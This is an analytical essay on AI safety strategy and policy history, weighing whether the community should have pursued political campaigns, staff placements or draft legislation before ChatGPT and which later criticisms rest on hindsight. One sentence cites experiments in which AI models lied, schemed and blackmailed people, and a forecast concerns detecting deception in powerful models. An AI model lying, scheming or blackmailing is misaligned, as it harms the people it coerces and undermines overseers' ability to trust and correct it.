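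Experts were much less receptive. Fortune (2017) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders criticised the speech. Several specialists replied to Musk in Scharping (2017), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Oren Etzioni thought AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". The writer Martin Ford considered the danger real but probably at least 30 to 50 years away, and warned against falling behind China. Toby Walsh wanted rules for existing AI, such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. He said his own survey showed machines as smart as people were at least 50 years off, so the problem did not need immediate attention. But the survey's median estimates were slightly under 50 years, with a 10% chance by about 2035.

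Hagemann, who worked at the Niskanen Center, also quoted the phrase "very unlikely" from a White House report to argue against Musk and against regulation. MIRI had welcomed the report nine months earlier.

The reaction to Musk's speech suggests what an organised campaign would have faced, although he was a celebrity speaking once, with no bill to offer. Politicians of both parties were willing to ask what they should do, but many of the experts they would have consulted next would have told them to do nothing about superintelligence.

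### A public campaign for binding rules

A campaign in 2016 could have worked only if someone had found a rule worth passing, legislators had acted without a crisis, and the rule had lasted long enough to affect the systems of the 2020s. Public opinion was not the main obstacle. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) describes a survey of 2,200 Americans in which 71% supported national regulation of AI and half agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat.

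The support was shallow, though. Nearly half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about AI, and only 37% strongly supported national regulation. Scherer did not expect AI to become a campaign issue soon, or the US to regulate it within the next four years.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports similarly mixed views from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. While 82% agreed that AI or robots needed careful management, respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks over the next ten years. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies.

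Zhang and Dafoe also had some respondents read a short article about an AI arms race with China, in which Stephen Hawking urged people to use AI for the common good instead of destroying civilisation. It did not change their views on military spending or cooperation with China. Another article, which quoted Musk on the risk of war, slightly reduced support for military spending. The effect of one article is weak evidence about what years of campaigning could achieve, but these results give no reason to think that the public only needed to hear the right warning.

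Scherer thought a book could change opinion quickly. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the American car industry in 1965, and national regulation soon followed. But cars were already killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, whereas no superintelligent machine had harmed anyone. *Superintelligence* reached a wide readership in 2014 without any comparable effect.

Later events are fair evidence here because the question is what would have happened, not what strategists should have predicted. Four years after ChatGPT, with AI constantly in the news, Congress has still not passed any of its three major proposals to regulate the most advanced systems. A few dozen people seem very unlikely to have got a stronger law through in 2016.

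The critics have a stronger case in Europe. Scherer doubted that AI regulation would become a priority there, yet the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Early campaigners might have influenced that proposal, but they would have had to guess in 2016 that Brussels was the right place to work. Taking part in an official consultation would probably also have served them better than a mass campaign.

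### Staff and advisers inside government

Placing people in government required fewer things to go right. Officials had to be willing to hire or consult these people, some of those placed had to stay until the subject became urgent, and they had to know what to recommend by then.

The White House consultation shows that officials were willing to consider AI safety concerns. The council discussed the safety problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set out and cited a MIRI paper on AI predictions. It also recommended research on longer-term risks, which was close to what the safety groups had requested. Nobody can tell whether it would have done so without their submissions.

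Better evidence comes from a later programme, which shows that a modest grant could buy access fairly quickly. Open Philanthropy gave the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in policy jobs, $2.9 million to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reports that by October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

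The funding also drew suspicion. Lazzaro, drawing on an investigation by *Politico*, described it as covert influence by an organisation with ties to leading AI companies. The coverage shows that the fellows had access and that this access had political drawbacks, but not that they changed any law.

Starting such a programme around 2018 would have been a small change from what happened, since Flynn was already recommending government careers and Open Philanthropy was about to fund CSET. The first fellows could have had four or five years of experience by the time ChatGPT appeared. But some would have left by then, and others might have spent those years in offices with no interest in advanced AI. A change of administration could also have undone their work. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

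A shortage of people was a more serious obstacle than a lack of money. A former FHI researcher later recalled a discussion in about 2019 of the growing hostility between people worried about AI safety and people working on AI ethics issues such as bias and discrimination. The researcher had specific ideas for reducing it, including having each group attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. Hiring someone to do this would have been cheap, but it is less clear whether FHI could have found and supervised the right person.

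### Draft proposals for a later opening

When Ducey asked in public what policymakers should do, Musk could describe only the outline of an agency. A prepared draft would not necessarily have become law in Arizona, but it would have given the governors something to take home and criticise.

For this approach to work, a political opening had to come, the draft had to suit the technology at that point, and somebody had to bring the draft to the right officials. Suiting the technology looks the hardest, because detailed bills go out of date.

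A proposal to monitor AI would look better in hindsight, and the sources from 2016 and 2017 suggest one. The council thought the government should watch AI developments worldwide for early signs of important changes. Obama was interested in benchmarks for general intelligence, and Musk wanted an agency that would begin by gaining insight into AI. A short proposal for a government office to track agreed milestones would have built on all three ideas without requiring anyone to accept that advanced AI was near.

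Researchers at the White House workshops had suggested milestones to watch for, such as progress from narrow tasks to broader and less structured ones, a single method that could do work that had previously needed several, and a system that could transfer what it had learned to new problems. GPT-3, with its wide range of abilities, would have given such an office something to report in 2020, though officials might still have ignored it.

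*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) gives some support for choosing an institution over a rule. Leicht thought the political opening after ChatGPT was too small for what safety advocates attempted. In his view, their push for binding rules left behind an organised opposition, especially after SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, failed. Government AI safety institutes met much less resistance and built up expertise. He admits that his argument is weaker if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, because credibility built slowly might then come too late.

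### Two explanations of 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release, governments took up a subject they had mostly set aside for years. One explanation is that the issue's prominence in people's minds mattered far more than anything the community had done beforehand. The White House had heard the basic arguments in 2016 and decided that they should hardly affect policy. By 2023, the arguments had changed much less than the technology, which anyone could now try. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the debate in Sweden, notes how much attention AI's promises and dangers received after ChatGPT, and cites earlier research that national media often have the most influence on the public agenda.

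The other explanation is that years of quiet groundwork helped. When politicians became interested, they could consult think tanks, trained staff and researchers who had studied the problem. The former FHI researcher credited Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* with some of the understanding of AI risk at the United Nations, though Ord and his colleagues have reason to remember the book as influential. Leicht singles out Britain as a country whose safety commitments survived a change of government, and Britain was home to FHI and GovAI. But it was also home to DeepMind, so its interest in AI may have had other causes.

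The two explanations are compatible. If political results depend on attention multiplied by preparation, then preparation produces almost nothing while attention is near zero and a good deal once attention rises. The lack of results before 2023 would then be weak evidence about whether the early work was useful. More policy drafts and trained staff could have produced more results once attention rose, even if nobody could have made it rise sooner.

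A fair test would compare governments that had similar public attention after ChatGPT but different amounts of earlier safety work. If the better-prepared governments had passed better policies, the groundwork would explain much of the difference. This comparison would be difficult because safety organisations tended to settle in places that already had AI companies and interested officials. Neither explanation, public attention or groundwork, favours a mass campaign in 2016. Campaigners would have struggled until the technology impressed people if public attention was decisive, and more of the quiet work would have been a better use of effort if groundwork was.

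### Would campaigning have polarised the issue?

The biggest unknown is whether an early campaign would have made AI safety a partisan cause. Polls since 2017 show no lasting partisan split among the American public. The 2023 data come from Marlatt's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans* (2023), and the 2026 data come from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

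| Date | What respondents supported | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | National regulation of AI | 74% | 73% |
| June 2023 | Heavy regulation of AI development | 50% | 57% |
| March 2026 | Regulating AI | 61% | 56% |

The table shows that Republicans and Democrats stayed fairly close together through three years of open campaigning after ChatGPT, which is some evidence against the fear that political work would inevitably split the public. The questions differed, so we can't tell from the table whether support rose or fell.

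Politicians, companies and activists can still divide over an issue when voters do not. Leicht describes opponents of SB 1047 who kept resisting after its supporters made substantial concessions, and he expected them to organise faster next time. In 2016 AI companies had less at stake and no such coalition existed, so a modest law might have met weaker opposition. But the community had fewer allies then, and a public that knew little about AI might have adopted the view of whichever party spoke first. Because nobody ran a large campaign before 2023, these polls cannot show what one would have achieved.

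## Which charges of error survive without hindsight?

Nobody ran a large political campaign on advanced AI before 2023. Many people have since said what the AI safety community should have done differently, but nearly all of them were writing after ChatGPT came out. A charge of error is fair if it rests on what strategists could have known, is supported by records from the time, names something better the community could have done, and would still hold if language models had stalled after GPT-2.

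### Verdicts since ChatGPT

The best-known charge comes from a LessWrong contributor who asked in 2023 why the community was so unprepared. The contributor complained that it had done too little groundwork for the arrival of public interest in AI, including media training, answers to predictable objections and contacts in politics. The contributor did not think the community should have campaigned before the public cared, or that alignment researchers should have dropped their work. Some replies disputed even this limited charge. One reader in Washington knew 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy and had met about 100 more, most of whom had started before 2022.

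In the same discussion, a safety researcher at an industry lab defended the community's record but conceded having expected alignment to become a mainstream subject more gradually. The researcher had assumed that the community's demands would grow slowly as more people were convinced, and thought that anyone who had expected a sudden change would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance.

Late in 2023, Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, criticised the assumption that society would miss the dangers of AI until too late or do little about them. He considered it false and cited President Biden's new executive order on AI safety as a clear sign. A LessWrong comment from the same period, apparently by Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, said that "doomers", people who think an AI catastrophe is likely, had been far too pessimistic about governance. But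 it added that the wave of interest in regulation was probably not feasible until after ChatGPT, so it does not support the case for a campaign in 2016.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports how 17 experts answered a question about the community's big mistakes. Nine complained of too much abstract argument and eight of insularity, while only three said the community had underrated politics and the public. The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024, so all the interviewees already knew about ChatGPT. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it. McLean also warns that the conversations covered different subjects, so if three people held a view, the other 14 did not necessarily reject it.

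Later critics wanted to move people and money into advocacy. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, closed in 2025 for lack of money. That year its head estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case. It reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover".

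These are arguments about what to do now, and they rely on recent evidence. The 2025 argument is based partly on experiments in which AI models lied, schemed and blackmailed people. It also includes the claim that radical uncertainty is appropriate only at the very beginning of a field. Governance research was at that stage in 2016, so by that standard radical uncertainty was appropriate for strategists that year.

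The main charges fall into three groups.

| Charge against the community | Judgement |
|---|---|
| It had no proposals ready | Real error, especially from 2019 |
| It was too sure that governments would not react | Real error by part of the community |
| It did little scenario planning | Real error |
| It treated a median forecast as a date | Real error where it happened, but with few documented cases |
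| It was slow to react after GPT-3 | Real error, though a milder one |
| It should have known AI would come this fast | Outcome bias |
| It should have campaigned in 2016 | Outcome bias |
| It should have talked openly about extinction sooner | Undecidable |
| It should not have relied on elites | Undecidable |
| It should have moved researchers into advocacy | Undecidable |

### No proposals ready

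The lack of proposals is the best-documented error. Flynn and Brundage both described the gap in 2017, and readers of Flynn's post explained at the time why research might take too long to fill it. Progress was slow. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy still saw no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI, or even on whether speeding it up would be good or bad. By 2023 he had a list of policies that he tentatively thought would help.

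Muehlhauser's uncertainty was a good reason not to lobby for a bill but a weaker reason not to draft one. A small organisation could have written a draft. The Center for AI Policy later wrote model legislation for a licensing system with independent audits, and met congressional staff more than 400 times in two years. A former employee admits that it hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs, and that disagreement about its direction was part of why two founding members left. A similar group in 2019 would probably have made similar mistakes, but fewer people would have been watching.

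A draft from 2019 would have needed rewriting after GPT-3 and again after ChatGPT, but by then the people working on it would have known which agencies had the relevant powers and which objections to expect. If AI had stalled after GPT-2, the work would have cost a few salaries, a reasonable amount to spend guarding against a danger the community's main funder had ranked among its highest priorities.

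The charge is weakest for the years before 2019, when the field was still short of both money and managers.

### Too sure about governments

Some members of the community expected governments to ignore advanced AI almost whatever happened, partly because of how they imagined it would arrive. Barnett quotes Yudkowsky in a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, imagining a small team that goes down to its basement and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. Governments could do little about a project that nobody had noticed. A LessWrong user objected to Barnett's reading because the debate was about whether such a machine could quickly become superhuman, not about who would build it. But a participant in the 2023 discussion remembered the lone inventor as the usual scenario in the early 2000s.

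By 2018 strategists had good reason to doubt that picture. OpenAI's figures on computing power suggested that leading systems would need more and more money and hardware, and would therefore come from large companies that governments could see and regulate. A secret breakthrough was still possible, but strategists could no longer safely dismiss politics on that basis.

The doubt about governments was also on record well before ChatGPT. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) discussed the tendency to imagine people walking into a disaster without reacting to it. He pointed out that people make enormous efforts to avoid catastrophes, and asked whether those who worried about existential risk were overlooking this. He acknowledged that they might have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it, and he thought it would be dangerous to do less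 about existential risk because of his argument.

Governments then started to act on AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Anyone following technology policy could have known about these measures, which showed that governments would regulate AI before it caused a catastrophe.

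Some evidence pointed the other way. In December 2021, Gooen (2021) observed in *Why don't governments seem to mind* that several companies now said openly that they were trying to build AGI, yet he saw very little public or official concern. He said he had written the post quickly and was no expert on policy. Many people had also just watched governments mishandle COVID-19.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed that example in a written debate in late 2021. Yudkowsky was sceptical of people who imagined beneficial government reactions from "some alternate nicer political universe" that had handled the pandemic differently. Ngo thought the pandemic was also evidence that people are very wary of new technology. A reader answered that governments were still funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The reader asked why anyone should expect officials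 who would not stop that research after a pandemic to respond well to AGI.

This was a fair argument for expecting bad policy, but not for expecting none. Yudkowsky agreed that his view ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI caused a disaster, and nothing since has refuted it. The error was to conclude that, because governments would probably respond badly, preparing for their response was pointless. The risk of poor decisions by officials is a reason to have a good draft policy and informed advisers ready.

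The charge of overconfidence holds regardless of what followed ChatGPT's release, because the evidence available beforehand was too weak to justify near-certainty that governments would stay passive. But it applies only to part of the community. Flynn was preparing people for a political opening in 2017, and Open Philanthropy predicted in 2019 that demands for government action would become more frequent.

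### Scenarios and dates

The community rarely worked through what it would do if politics changed suddenly. In 2017, Ben Garfinkel called for a list of scenarios, but a participant in the 2023 discussion said the community had not discussed a sudden shift in what politicians would take seriously. Another participant reported a superforecaster's complaint that people in the community "don't actually do scenario analysis".

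These memories could be selective, and somebody, perhaps at a policy group, may have written such a plan and kept it private. But the laboratory researcher's surprise at the suddenness of 2023 is harder to explain if a plan was circulating widely, and the field was small enough that a well-placed member would probably have heard of one.

The community could have prepared for government interest in AI without predicting what would cause it. A dozen people could have spent a few days asking what they would want ready if an accident, a military breakthrough or an impressive product made governments interested. Media training, a short list of requests and a few willing experts would have been useful in each case. Defenders point to all the futures that people might have prepared for in vain, but this preparation would have taken so little effort that it would have been worthwhile even if AI had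 stalled.

Treating a median forecast as the arrival date is also a mistake whatever happens later, because it ignores the chance of earlier arrival. It is harder to say who made this mistake. Karnofsky and Cotton-Barratt did not, since both gave weight to early arrival. One of the clearest examples is Toby Walsh, who was outside the community and in 2017 cited his own survey as a reason not to hurry.

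Ordinary members may well have reasoned as Walsh did. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that the consensus before GPT-3 was for long timelines, and several later writers say people underestimated how soon AI would matter. None of this shows whether people ignored the chance of short timelines or considered it and chose other work. The charge is valid as a criticism of a way of thinking, but there is not enough evidence to apply it to the people who set the community's priorities.

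### Slow to react after GPT-3

Strategists had less excuse for a relaxed plan in 2021 than in 2016, because the case that general AI could arrive early was public by then. Some people changed their minds quickly. One participant in the 2023 discussion had mostly ignored the type of network behind GPT-2, believing that general AI would need a different design. That participant took it seriously once GPT-3 could learn from a few examples and write short programs. The distraction of the pandemic excuses a delay of some months, but hardly one of two years.

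The best evidence that the community could have changed course earlier comes from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. In a reply to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, he said that by 2022 he could see a flood of interest coming. He expected AI models to pass a certain score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in 2023, and thought Google would then see AI as a mortal threat to its search engine. Before ChatGPT came out, he had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

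Hendrycks therefore did much less technical work in 2022 and spent the time on outreach and introductory documents, some for experts and some for the public. One project was a competition for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk.

Hendrycks wrote this account after the event, when people tend to remember being more certain than they were. But his behaviour in 2022 supports it. Another participant in the discussion remembered entering the competition in the middle of that year and winning money. Hendrycks also admitted that he could not claim foresight for his organisation's newsletter, which started only in 2023.

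His reasons included test scores, which anyone could have followed, and talk at a party, which is weak evidence because a guest at a different party might have come away with the opposite impression. A free chatbot, rather than a benchmark score, drew the public's attention. His decision shows that a strategist could act on the trend before ChatGPT, but one person's good call does not show that everyone else was careless.

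The competition also shows that the habit of restraint was still strong. Many LessWrong users objected to it because it looked like political advocacy, and one of its organisers thought the controversy discouraged people who wanted to do such work. The objectors were slowing down a cheap experiment, but the same organiser said that nearly all the entries were poor.

Even superforecasters were often slow to change their forecasts in these years. The stronger charge is that the community was slow to change its preparations, since people could see that advanced AI had become more likely to arrive early even if their median forecast stayed the same. This criticism would be fair even if progress had stopped with GPT-3, but it is milder because the community had only about two years to act.

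### Charges that depend on the ending

The evidence available at the time does not support the charge that strategists should have known AI would come this fast. The LessWrong contributor wondered whether everyone had paid too little attention to GPT-2, but its results were compatible with either continued gains or a plateau. If progress had stopped there, nobody would now blame strategists for failing to predict GPT-4.

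Yudkowsky made a fairer criticism of his own forecasts in his debate with Ngo. He said he had concentrated on how an AI might improve itself and had missed the duller possibility that companies would get powerful systems by using far more computing power. He blamed this partly on paying too much attention to an audience persuaded by Hanson's arguments for slow progress, and thought the mistake was harder to avoid in 2008 than in 2018. This criticism is about how he reasoned, so it would still apply if AI had stalled.

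The charge that the community should have campaigned in 2016 fails mainly because nobody has described a campaign that was likely to work, or one whose risk of backfiring was so low that a careful strategist would have had to accept it. The charge looks much stronger to someone who already knows that AI became a major political issue in 2023.

The CeSIA article contains the best argument for starting early. It cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that persuasion takes repetition. If legislators need to hear a warning many times from different people, a campaign that started in 2016 would have had seven more years to repeat it than one that started in 2023. But the same result implies that a few dozen people would have persuaded very few legislators to worry about something they could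 not yet see. The need for repetition better supports holding regular private briefings from about 2019, once the community had more money and staff.

### Charges that nobody can settle

Nobody knows whether the community could have talked openly about extinction much sooner. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says experts warned his colleagues at the advocacy group ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or superintelligence. ControlAI tried anyway, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign for binding regulation.

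By one unimpressed reader's count, only 35 of the 112 sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and 33 had signed a separate motion that month about the dangers of AI chatbots. Searches on five of the 35 turned up only one who had spoken about superintelligence. The reader also did not know who the experts were or exactly what they had said, so nobody else can check how wrong the experts were.

Even if ControlAI's results are as good as Alfour believes, they are weak evidence about the years before 2023. The evidence he shares most often with lawmakers is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction. A campaigner in 2019 had neither a statement like that nor ChatGPT to point to. But nobody tried a comparable series of briefings in those years, so the fear of ridicule was never properly tested.

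Some organisations stayed quiet even after 2023. The head of CeSIA regrets removing a page about risks from its website to look more institutional. About ten organisations made a joint submission that named no specific risk, and CeSIA declined to sign it for that reason. These cases suggest that the caution was partly a habit, but they don't show how much harm it did.

The decision to work through experts and officials instead of the public is equally hard to judge. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), thinks it left AI safety without voters who would make it a priority, but he also credits it with some of AI safety's biggest successes. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates several times, and Leicht traces Britain's AI Safety Institute and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park largely to those meetings. A movement with more public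 support might have had less access to Sunak. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that activists are still divided over whether to copy the climate movement's public campaigns.

The ratio of researchers to advocates cannot settle the third dispute. The CeSIA article estimates that the United States has 3.6 AI governance researchers for each advocate, but no one knows the right ratio, and it would have been different when the field had no proposals to advocate. A critic would have to estimate what an extra advocate in 2018 would have achieved and what research would have gone undone, and the available evidence does not allow either estimate.

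### Defending restraint by its results

Defenders of the community's restraint also judge it by outcomes. One participant in the 2023 discussion denied that the community had failed, because public communication had gone so well since ChatGPT: newspapers were sympathetic, prominent scientists had signed statements and the British government was spending money on AI safety. The participant credited the community's 20 years of groundwork. But if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the groundwork would have been the same and none of these successes would have happened, so they cannot show that the earlier decisions were good.

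The results also changed quickly. By 2025 Leicht was writing that governments had publicly rejected the idea of safety policy and that the methods of 2023 were obsolete. A reader who judged the decisions made before 2023 by their results would have praised them one year and condemned them two years later, without learning anything new about the decisions.

Others defend restraint by pointing to the opposition that later advocates met. In his earlier article on the fight over California's SB 1047, Leicht doubted that the advocates' efforts had made strong safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He thought smaller AI accidents might have drawn attention to the problem anyway. This is useful evidence for planning a campaign now, but it does much less to justify a decision in 2017, when different people would have been fighting over different proposals.

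Flynn and Open Philanthropy had a better defence, because they wrote about the danger of premature action before anyone knew how later campaigns would go, in 2017 and 2019. Their reasons for caution were sound when applied to binding rules on advanced AI, and the defeat of SB 1047 doesn't strengthen or weaken those reasons.

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, explained the opposition more generally. He argued that the community's methods, such as raising large sums and seeking influence in governments and companies, look like attempts to gain power, and that people resist such attempts whatever the motive. He recommended more openness with the public. A later reviewer scored the essay zero, believing that AI safety would become polarised in the United States as soon as it became prominent, whatever advocates did. If that is right, years of silence only postponed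 the problem. But American voters of both parties still largely agree about regulating AI, so it is too early to call polarisation inevitable.

Hindsight can also make speaking out look like a mistake. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that a violent attack inspired by writing about AI doom may have been a foreseeable consequence of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition. To show that it was foreseeable, someone would need to find a warning from before the attack that raising the alarm first could lead to this kind of violence.

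Lack of staff is the defence that holds up best. It rests on facts about the period, and critics who reject it have to say what people should have stopped doing. Even so, defenders sometimes justify decisions by their later results. The former FHI researcher who recalled that nobody had time for outreach in 2019 argued that Toby Ord was right to write *The Precipice* instead, because people at the United Nations later read it. Ord could not have known they would, but he did know that a book can reach people its author will never meet, which was already a good reason to write one.

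### Who had said so before?

Several critics claim that they saw the problem coming, and their records vary. Schubert's is the clearest, because he doubted in 2016 that governments would stay passive, for reasons unrelated to language models. He applied the same doubt in 2022, when Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote a scenario in which the public forgets AI disasters as quickly as oil spills. Schubert objected that people would worry more about a new, poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year than about oil spills.

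The comment apparently by Ngo says that he and others predicted the pessimists' mistake in discussions with Yudkowsky and another user. The 2021 debate partly supports this. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on governments and accused him of choosing pessimistic interpretations, but he also said that the hopeful version was not his main prediction. He allowed that governments might react, but he did not forecast the events of 2023. The comment is somewhat more credible because its writer also admits having been too pessimistic about OpenAI's policy of releasing models gradually. As an OpenAI employee, though, Ngo had an interest in that policy looking good.

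Barnett says he had expected broad regulation for over a year before his post, and one reader gave him full credit for seeing it early. Another agreed that much of the community had been wrong but thought Barnett was counting on regulation that had not yet happened. That reader had a point, since the executive order that had encouraged Barnett lasted little more than a year. Barnett's most precise forecast is still unresolved. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

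People who thought the events of 2023 had been obvious still struggled to predict what came next. One participant in that year's discussion was almost certain that a candidate would seize on AI in the 2024 presidential election and thought it might become a central issue, which it did not. This does not refute criticism of the earlier years, but it shows how hard political timing is to predict, even after ChatGPT had become widely known.

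Many of those arguing also have something to gain. The head of CeSIA tells readers to discount the case for advocacy because CeSIA does advocacy. Alfour was promoting ControlAI's programme, and Hendrycks described his successes while his organisation was raising money for a writer. On the other side, the former FHI researcher and the laboratory researcher were defending how they had spent their careers. The laboratory researcher thought that privately advising decision-makers had gone well but warned that the public would see little evidence of it.

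The public record of private work like this is incomplete, because officials and their advisers often cannot discuss what they achieved and organisations rarely publish plans they abandoned. Critics may therefore underestimate how much preparation took place, and defenders can claim successes that nobody can check. Internal memos from 2019 to 2022 would help more than more interviews would, especially memos showing which policy projects funders considered and why they turned them down.
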